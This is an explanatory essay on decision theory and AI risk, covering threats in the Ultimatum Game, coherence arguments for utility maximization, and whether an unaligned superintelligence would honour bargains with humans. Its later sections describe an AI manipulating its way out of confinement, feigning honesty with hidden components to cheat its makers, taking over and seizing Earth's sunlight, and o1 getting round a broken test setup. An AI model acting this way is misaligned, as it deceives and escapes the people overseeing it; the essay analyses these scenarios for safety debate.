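Suppose the players can read each other's source code. Against a naive opponent, you can adopt the policy "Nuke unless you cooperate, and if you cooperate I'll defect." She gets 0 by cooperating and −100 by doing anything else, so she cooperates and you get 5. Now suppose your opponent is a rock resting on the Defect button. The same policy gets you −100, while defecting gets you 1. So you defect, and the rock also gets 1, which is more than the naive player got.

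Yudkowsky concludes that an agent should build in the ability to move from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but not the ability to answer a threat of Nuke by cooperating. Moving to mutual cooperation raises the agent's payoff from 1 to 3, and a rock can't do it. He also concedes that threats work on agents who are bad at decision theory. He told Alexander that anyone who offers you $1 in the Ultimatum Game would probably offer you all $10 if you rigged a doomsday bomb to go off otherwise.

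### Is refusing an offer a threat too?

By the rock test, refusing an unfair offer in the Ultimatum Game is a threat. Yudkowsky says that you still harvest a field that yields less grain than you think you deserve, and you would likewise take $4 from a rock every time. Refusing $4 from a proposer one time in six makes sense only because the proposer might respond by offering more. Forum readers have raised this objection repeatedly. They were still discussing it in July 2026 under the title *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?*, where a commenter linked to *Probabilistic Negotiation*.

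Yudkowsky's answer to Alexander contains a second test that handles the case better. He describes the vote for Trump as hurting both sides compared with what they would do if they "had never heard of each other". A refused proposer gets nothing, just as if she had never met the responder, while the victim of a nuke ends up far worse off than if she had never met the attacker. This also explains why a proposer wants the game to take place and a victim of extortion wishes it hadn't. The test separates a trader from a robber who demands half of a merchant's silk and will burn it all if she refuses. Once the robber makes his demand, the payoffs are the same as in the Ultimatum Game, but without him the merchant would have kept all her silk.

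The second test depends on what would have happened without coordination, which is unclear in Michigan. If Muslim voters would have voted for Harris anyway, as the lesser evil, then staying home hurts both sides compared with no coordination, and Yudkowsky's own recommendation starts to look like a threat. If they would have stayed home anyway, they can fairly bargain with their votes.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes a similar case at a financial technology company. Before an annual review, an employee told their boss how likely they were to stay after each possible outcome: 100% after the top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% after being put on an improvement plan. The rating was average, a ten-sided die came up 6, and the employee stayed. Quitting would have left the boss no worse off than if the two had never met. But the employee said they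 were unlikely to leave otherwise, so the chance of quitting existed mainly to influence the rating. One reader warned that colleagues in most workplaces would see this as a nasty trick.

Yudkowsky concedes that his concept of a threat is "not theoretically solid". He told Alexander that when readers of *Project Lawful* tried to define the concept, they produced the longest discussion thread in the novel's history. The baseline test gives a sensible answer to the refusal objection in the plain Ultimatum Game, but he has no general account of which baseline to use.

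### An agent that nukes rocks

The writer who quoted Yudkowsky's comment in May 2025 had a different objection. Yudkowsky says that nobody would have a reason to nuke a rock. The writer imagines a bully who does have a reason, because other victims are watching and would all turn into rocks if that let them escape his demands. The bully nukes the occasional rock to keep the rest convinced that they should surrender. He has in effect become a rock himself, because he always plays the aggressive move, and the writer asks whether an LDT agent would really rather get both of them nuked than give in.

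In his comment, Yudkowsky makes an exception for opponents who will accept a loss to punish particular ways of deciding, and this bully is one of them. The exception is narrow, because the bully gets 5 from each victim who surrenders and −100 from each one who refuses. He does better than the 3 he could get by cooperating with everyone only if fewer than about one victim in 52 refuses. If refusal is at all common, nobody has a reason to become this bully, which is a good argument for wanting to live among people who refuse. The argument is less help to a single victim whose bully has already committed himself. She gets 0 by surrendering and −100 by refusing, which puts her in much the same position as the victim in Schwarz's blackmail case.

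Some of Yudkowsky's readers extend the refusal rule to cover her. If she surrenders with probability just under 103/105, or about 98%, the bully averages slightly less than 3 and would do better to cooperate. She averages about −1.9, a small loss in exchange for removing his incentive to bully. But an agent who follows this rule gives in to nearly every such threat, which is hard to reconcile with Yudkowsky's advice to be a rock. The bully also does so little worse than he would by cooperating that a few victims who always surrender would make bullying profitable again.

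How you should respond to something that won't yield depends on whether someone designed it that way. Everyone should swerve to avoid a boulder that has come loose by itself. But Yudkowsky says that if you think somebody designed a robot to reject every offer below $9, you should offer it $9 at most 55% of the time. Otherwise people would have a reason to turn themselves into such robots. This seems right, but anyone who can pass off a designed robot as a natural one would still gain from it.

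### Commitment races

The refusal rule works by changing the other side's incentives, so it fails if the other side doesn't take it into account. This is Anthony DiGiovanni's main criticism in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*. He calls the approach the Fair Policy, which means committing to a fair demand and rejecting unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He argues that it prevents conflict only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the other agent chooses its policy as a best response to yours.

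He finds neither likely. Agents who must commit before they communicate would all adopt the Fair Policy only if their decision procedures were so alike that one agent's choice settled the others'. Two agents can share a decision theory and still differ in how they model the situation or which evidence they consider important. An agent also won't adjust its demand to be a best response to the others' demands, because that would let them exploit it, and they may reason the same way.

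This leads to a commitment race, in which each side tries to bind itself to a demand before it learns the other's. Suppose two agents must each fix a demand for a share of the $10 in advance. An agent who demands $9 averages just under $5 from followers of the refusal rule, gets $9 from pushovers, and gets nothing from another agent who demands $9. An agent who demands $5 gets $5 from rule followers and pushovers, and averages about 56 cents from agents who demand $9. Demanding $9 therefore earns more on average if an agent expects to meet more than about one pushover for every seven rivals who demand $9. Followers of the rule could reject low offers more often, as people in the experiments do, but honest disagreements would then cost more.

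Since Yudkowsky thinks that an LDT agent can follow the best policy without binding itself to it, others have inferred that updateless agents have no reason to race to commit. DiGiovanni grants that updatelessness would save an agent from a rash commitment made before it thought of a fairer solution. But an updateless agent also refuses to let the other's demand weaken its own position. When two such agents meet, neither responds to the other's demand, so they are playing Chicken, and each has reason to hold firm if it expects the other to give in. Both may expect this, in which case both hold firm.

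Yudkowsky thought an elegant solution to the Ultimatum Game was more likely because programs that can read each other's code manage to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma. DiGiovanni replies that the two problems differ in kind. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection and only need a way to get there. In the Ultimatum Game, the players want different outcomes, however clever they are.

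In an older proposal, Yudkowsky tries to make disagreement less harmful. Each side starts from the outcome it considers fair and, if the other rejects it, moves through a series of outcomes that are worse for both until they meet. Neither side gains by exaggerating what it considers fair, and they avoid a fight. DiGiovanni objects that an agent might not agree to the procedure. If it expects the other side to back down, it may refuse to take part, since making a clash less damaging would encourage the other side to demand more. The other side could promise not to, but it would have to prove what it would have demanded in a situation that never arose.

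In the comments, a reader suggested reasons for moderation that assume less. An agent might simulate its opponent and see that a high demand will fail, or it might know from experience that most others accept only roughly fair splits. DiGiovanni agreed that both were possible, but said an agent could also see that its opponent had committed to a high demand, and so settle for less. He thinks fair demands will be more common than aggressive ones because more agents accept them. He also expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict overall, but thinks confidence in this is unwarranted. The reader then asked why people should work on this when future AI systems could solve it. DiGiovanni answered that AI systems may face high-stakes bargaining before they are good at it, and that the people who build them may already have locked in bad commitments.

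## Would a superintelligence maximize utility, and would it bargain with humans?

Yudkowsky's advice about offers and threats is meant for agents with definite, consistent aims. He expects a superintelligence to behave like one, as if it gave every outcome a value and chose the action with the highest expected value. His best-known argument for this, called a coherence argument, is that an agent that behaves otherwise will pursue dominated strategies. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none.

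### Paying to go in circles

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers pineapple pizza to mushroom, onion to pineapple, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a mushroom slice and pays a penny to swap it for pineapple. She then swaps the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom, both for free. She is back to mushroom and a penny poorer, so she would have done better to refuse every swap.

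To have a utility function, an agent needs a consistent way to weigh risks as well as a consistent ranking of outcomes. Suppose you get a prize only if a coin lands heads, and a switch decides which prize. Setting A gives you $1 million for certain, and setting B gives you a 90% chance of $5 million. Once the coin has landed heads, many people would choose the certain million. But before the toss, A gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, and many of the same people prefer B. They would pay a cent to set the switch to B before the toss and, after heads, another cent to set it back to A. An agent that multiplies values by probabilities never does this, because halving both chances doesn't change which option it prefers.

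Yudkowsky accepts that a real machine could have some inconsistencies, since some circular preferences may take too much computation to avoid. But humans couldn't spot these either, so the machine's preferences would still look consistent to us. He thinks any process strong enough to produce a superintelligence would remove the kinds of waste that humans can predict.

Yudkowsky made two other arguments for maximization in his 2024 Twitter thread *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. The first is that a lazy AI, one that stops once its results are good enough, could meet its own standard by building a successor that isn't lazy. The second is that he expects training to give an AI a jumble of goals. He argues that a goal covering the whole world is simpler than one with limits on space, time and effort, so at least one of the AI's goals would probably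 benefit from a little more energy, which would be enough to give the AI a reason to enclose the Sun. Both arguments are about what is likely, and the first shows only that a lazy AI might build a maximizer.

### Is there a coherence theorem?

In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley, who posts as EJT, argues that no theorem proves that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies if it can't be represented as an expected utility maximizer. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, identifies four axioms that an agent's preferences must satisfy for such a representation to exist, but it doesn't mention dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show how an agent can accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they restrict only its beliefs. The complete class theorem comes closest, since it links undominated policies to expected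 utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete.

Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. Thornley points out that neither may be true. You might have no preference between a Fabergé egg and your long-lost wedding album. If you were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make you prefer the egg. If you still have no preference with the dollar added, you have what he calls a preferential gap.

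The agent prefers the egg (A) to the egg minus a dollar (A−), but has no preference between the album (B) and either of them. It starts with A and swaps it for B. Somebody then offers it A− in exchange for B. If it accepts, it has the egg again but is a dollar poorer.

But its preferences don't require it to accept. Thornley's agent follows the rule "never choose anything worse than an option I turned down". Having given up A, it refuses A− and keeps the album. Refusing doesn't go against its preferences, since it didn't prefer A− to B. Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences if the agent's strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from them.

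The rule doesn't prevent every loss. Suppose the agent can swap A for B and then B for A+, the egg with an extra dollar. If it keeps A, it passes up something strictly better. Thornley uses this case against a rule from the researcher John Wentworth, under which an agent trades only for something it prefers to what it has. Thornley's own rule permits the first swap but doesn't require it. To rule out the loss, the agent would also have to compare complete plans before it starts and discard any that end worse than another.

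Yudkowsky replied in the comments by offering to supply the missing axiom himself. Wherever the agent had no preference, he would swap its goods in whichever direction lost it money, and he didn't expect it to object. Thornley answered that his agent does object to exactly the swap that would leave it worse off. Yudkowsky then asked for a concrete example of something that steers the future powerfully, can't be viewed as maximizing expected utility, and still isn't dominated. He said a rock wouldn't count, because it avoids losses only by having no preferences. Thornley said that a rock can be treated as indifferent between all options, which makes its preferences complete, and again described his agent using A, A− and B. Yudkowsky wanted to see what such an agent would do in particular situations, and they didn't settle what would count as a satisfactory example.

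Yudkowsky's own decision theory makes it hard for him to object to the rule itself. Standard arguments against preferential gaps depend on the assumption that an agent ignores options it can no longer reach. But his hitchhiker pays the driver after reaching the city, when refusing can no longer lose her the ride. If a policy can give her a reason to pay, it can also give Thornley's agent a reason to turn down A−.

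Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, raised a stronger objection, that an agent that always acts consistently with its past choices will eventually look from the outside as if it had complete preferences. Thornley agreed that this would happen once the agent had made a wide enough variety of choices, though that might take a very long time or never happen.

Thornley also became less sure that an advanced AI would know its future trades. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but has no preference between A and C. It might choose C, pay a cent to upgrade to B, and pay another cent to upgrade to A, when it could have had A for free. An agent that foresees the upgrades avoids this by choosing A at the start. Thornley accepted that AIs without such foresight might have a reason to have transitive preferences, but he still denied that any similar argument forces them to have complete preferences.

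Several readers thought Thornley was attacking a claim that few people had made. One compared the title to denying that there are theorems about voting because their assumptions don't always hold. Thornley later maintained that the argument he had stated was prominent on LessWrong for a long time, whether or not it was the best version. He also granted that people who try to build the most powerful agent they can may well end up with something close to a maximizer. But he rejects the idea that a powerful agent that starts out with gaps will have to get rid of them to avoid exploitation. This matters for safety because he has since proposed building agents with gaps so that they won't resist being shut down.

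### Pressure toward goals

Even a valid coherence theorem wouldn't show that an AI will pursue goals in a dangerous way. The AI researcher Rohin Shah has argued that almost any behavior maximizes some utility function if the function can be defined over entire histories. Thornley describes an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. The agent is wasting money if it cares about flavors, but it is getting what it wants if it cares about making that sequence of trades. We can't predict whether it will change its behavior until we know what its preferences are about.

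Katja Grace responds to Shah with a weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (AI Impacts, 2021). She argues that incoherence creates pressure toward goal-directedness, because an agent with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards in some situations and so has a reason to make them more consistent. She allows that those situations may never arise. Working out consistent values for everything also takes effort, which counteracts the pressure and can outweigh the losses that consistency prevents. Her claim doesn't depend on a theorem about all agents, but it leaves open how far an AI will move toward maximizing before the gains stop being worth the effort.

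In the 2024 thread, Yudkowsky describes a stronger pressure from the companies that build AI. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider the project a failure and build another. His evidence is a security exercise that OpenAI gave its o1 model, in which the software o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model scanned the network, found a misconfigured control interface, and started a new copy of the target with a command that printed the secret text it was looking for. Yudkowsky attributes this persistence to training that rewarded o1 for reaching correct answers, which also taught it to notice errors and try other approaches. He compares it with Stockfish, a chess program that fights for every pawn without emotion, and argues that a version that gave pawns away once a win was certain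 would be harder to build.

The o1 episode is good evidence that training on hard problems makes an AI persist within a task. It is weaker evidence that an AI will want all the sunlight, since o1 was still doing what its testers had asked.

### Would it keep a bargain?

In a 2022 tweet, Will Eden suggested that an AI with alien goals (the usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible) might leave humanity a few stars for game-theoretic reasons. Nate Soares replied in an essay to which Yudkowsky contributed several paragraphs. Soares thought people had mistaken the ability of logical decision theory (LDT) agents to cooperate for friendliness.

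He begins with a variation on Newcomb's problem. Someone puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another without predicting the agent's choice, and an LDT agent takes both boxes. It leaves money behind only when the boxes' contents depend on its choice. For the same reason, it defects in the prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, unless it expects to meet many other players who would punish it for defecting.

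Suppose you have a paperclip maximizer locked in a computer and offer to release it in exchange for half the universe. Soares expects it to manipulate its way out, but sets that possibility aside. You study its code but can't follow all of it, and you put the chance that it will keep its word at 50%. That gives you a quarter of the universe on average. This seems better than waiting for a rival laboratory to release something worse, so you let it out.

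Once free, the AI considers whether you would have kept it locked up if it had been going to cheat. You would have released it anyway, because you couldn't tell an honest AI from a treacherous one. Breaking the bargain gets it a whole universe of paperclips instead of half, so it cheats. It would keep its word only if your decision had depended on what this particular AI would later do.

The AI has a reason to make its mind easy for you to read, but it has a stronger reason to appear honest while planning to cheat. It could include a hidden component that humans would miss but more capable trading partners would notice, and then cheat only the humans. You would also need to specify what you wanted done with your half in terms the AI couldn't misinterpret. Soares argues that anyone who could solve these problems could probably build an AI that helps humanity without a bargain. They could also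 keep the maximizer in storage unless it designed a trustworthy successor that would spend 0.1% of the universe on paperclips and the rest on what humans value.

Asking for less makes the bargain only somewhat easier. A star system is about 10⁻²⁴ of the resources within reach, so giving one up is worthwhile for the AI if the chance that its release depended on its honesty is greater than about 10⁻²⁴. To get the chance below that, the AI would need about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide. Soares guesses that a superintelligence could get this evidence by examining what its makers had checked and missed. This is the least secure step in his argument, because the AI would have to be almost as sure of its reasoning about the bargain as of the facts about its makers.

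### Wei Dai's challenge

Wei Dai, who first proposed updateless decision theory, replied that Yudkowsky was partly responsible for the belief Soares was criticizing. In a forum discussion about 15 years earlier, Yudkowsky had argued that smart players would cooperate even in rounds where they could defect unseen, because weaker players would otherwise foresee the defection. Dai thought this implied that humans could "cooperate" by building an unaligned superintelligence and expect it to treat them well in return.

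Yudkowsky doubted that he had ever called advanced LDT agents friendly, as opposed to good at coordinating with each other. He explained that by a "dumb player" he had meant one who couldn't work out which rounds were private but could still simulate the other players accurately. He hadn't realized they were discussing humans and apologized for the misunderstanding. Dai pointed out that the article they had been discussing mentioned humans in its first paragraph, and that Yudkowsky had applied the argument to Dai's own reasoning.

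The old comments support Dai's account of what they were discussing. But in one of them, Yudkowsky also warned Dai that Dai would lose out if smart agents calculated that he wasn't predicting them correctly, because his action then wouldn't depend on theirs. Soares's argument relies on the same condition. Yudkowsky seems to have changed his view of how well humans can meet it.

### Trading for sunlight

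Humans might still hope for ordinary trade, offering goods and services in return for being left alone. In the thread about the Sun, Yudkowsky compares this to getting the $77 from Arnault by selling him an Oreo cookie. For that to work, Arnault must value the cookie at more than $77 and be unable to get one elsewhere for less.

People who expect trade to protect humanity often cite David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, which shows that two countries can gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 26 hours to make 30 hotdogs and 30 buns without trade, and Sylvania needs 50. If Freedonia makes 30 extra buns and trades them for 15 of Sylvania's hotdogs, Freedonia needs 25 hours and Sylvania needs 45.

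The calculation assumes that Sylvania's workers will exist whatever happens. A superintelligence could take Earth's sunlight instead of trading for it. It would gain from leaving us the light only if it valued what we made with that light more than what it could make itself. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but owners sent many to the glue factory because their work no longer paid for their hay.

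Yudkowsky adds that if a superintelligence did care about us, the size of the solar system would hardly matter. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, a tiny fraction of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

### Paying from worlds where humanity succeeds

Days after the thread appeared, David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) proposed a way to give an unaligned AI a reason to spare Earth. Some civilizations like ours might build an AI that shares their values and go on to settle much of the universe. They could then run convincing simulations of societies about to build advanced AI. If an unaligned AI takes over in a simulation but permanently commits itself to leaving the humans free on their planet, the simulators would give it ten real planets. If it harms the humans, or investigates whether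 it is in a simulation before making the commitment, it would get at most a server to run on.

An AI that takes over our world can't be sure that it isn't in one of these simulations. Let s be the probability that it is. If it values each planet equally, its expected gain and loss from sparing Earth are:

- Gain: s × 10 planets
- Loss: (1 − s) × 1 planet

Sparing Earth is the better choice if s is above 1/11, or about 9%. The AI can still take the rest of the universe.

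Matolcsi designed the offer to avoid problems that Soares had found in similar schemes. Soares had considered a scheme in which an AI gives humans half the universe, and they then use 1% of the universe to reward simulated copies of it. The AI would end up with 51% by cooperating and 100% by refusing. Matolcsi's rewards come from worlds where humanity never lost control, and they exceed what he asks the AI to give. Soares had also argued that an LDT agent would ignore a plan to punish its copies, because that would be a threat. Matolcsi offers a reward and promises not to mistreat an AI that refuses.

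Soares had raised other objections in the comments on his own essay. He wrote that thinking humanity has a 20% chance of success doesn't imply that 20% of the possible futures branching from the present go well, because the outcome may already be nearly settled. If success required 75 independent coincidences, each with a 50% chance, the survivors couldn't get back a single star by trading everything they had.

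The price depends on how often civilizations succeed. Let w be the share of comparable worlds that succeed and f the share in which an unaligned AI takes over. If each successful world runs N simulations and pays r planets for each, the odds that an AI is in a simulation are Nw to f. Sparing Earth then pays if N × r × w is greater than f, so each successful world must offer more than f/w planets in total:

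- If 20% of worlds succeed and the rest fail: more than 4 planets
- If one in a million succeeds: about a million planets
- If one in 2⁷⁵ succeeds: about 4 × 10²² planets

Running more simulations doesn't lower this total, although it allows a smaller reward in each one. Matolcsi thinks humanity's chances are far higher than one in 2⁷⁵. He also argues that the relevant worlds include those that diverged from ours 200 years ago, and other civilizations enough like ours to think of the same plan. This is a good reply to Soares's figure, because the plan depends on whether the AI could be in one of their simulations, not on whether our own world could still have been saved.

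Soares also doubted that survivors would know what to give an AI in return, since one might want paperclips and another gold obelisks. In Matolcsi's version, survivors can observe the AI in the simulation and let it use its planets as it likes, within moral limits. Matolcsi answers the objection that survivors would rather spend their resources on themselves by saying that a few people who care about saving others could provide the resources, and he promises to contribute. He admits that the trade is bad for someone who wants as much value in the universe as possible, because it gives up several planets to save one.

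The plan also depends on the AI being unable to tell that its world is real. Soares thinks it could tell, because reality contains far more computing power than any simulation, so the AI could solve problems there that it couldn't solve in a simulation. Matolcsi therefore requires the AI to commit before it becomes much smarter. He also points out that the simulators could tamper with its senses and even its reasoning. But a simulator with different aims might reward an AI for something else, and if the AI thinks many such simulators are equally likely, it has no particular reason to please the ones who care about humans.

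Sparing Earth may also require the AI to give up more than one planet. The quickest way to start settling space might be to turn Earth into a factory, and Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay could lose the AI up to one part in 100 million of everything it could reach. He thinks survivors could offer ten times that. He is less hopeful about the takeover itself. The simulators would reduce the reward for each person killed, but an AI in a hurry might still use weapons of mass destruction if they improved its chance of winning.
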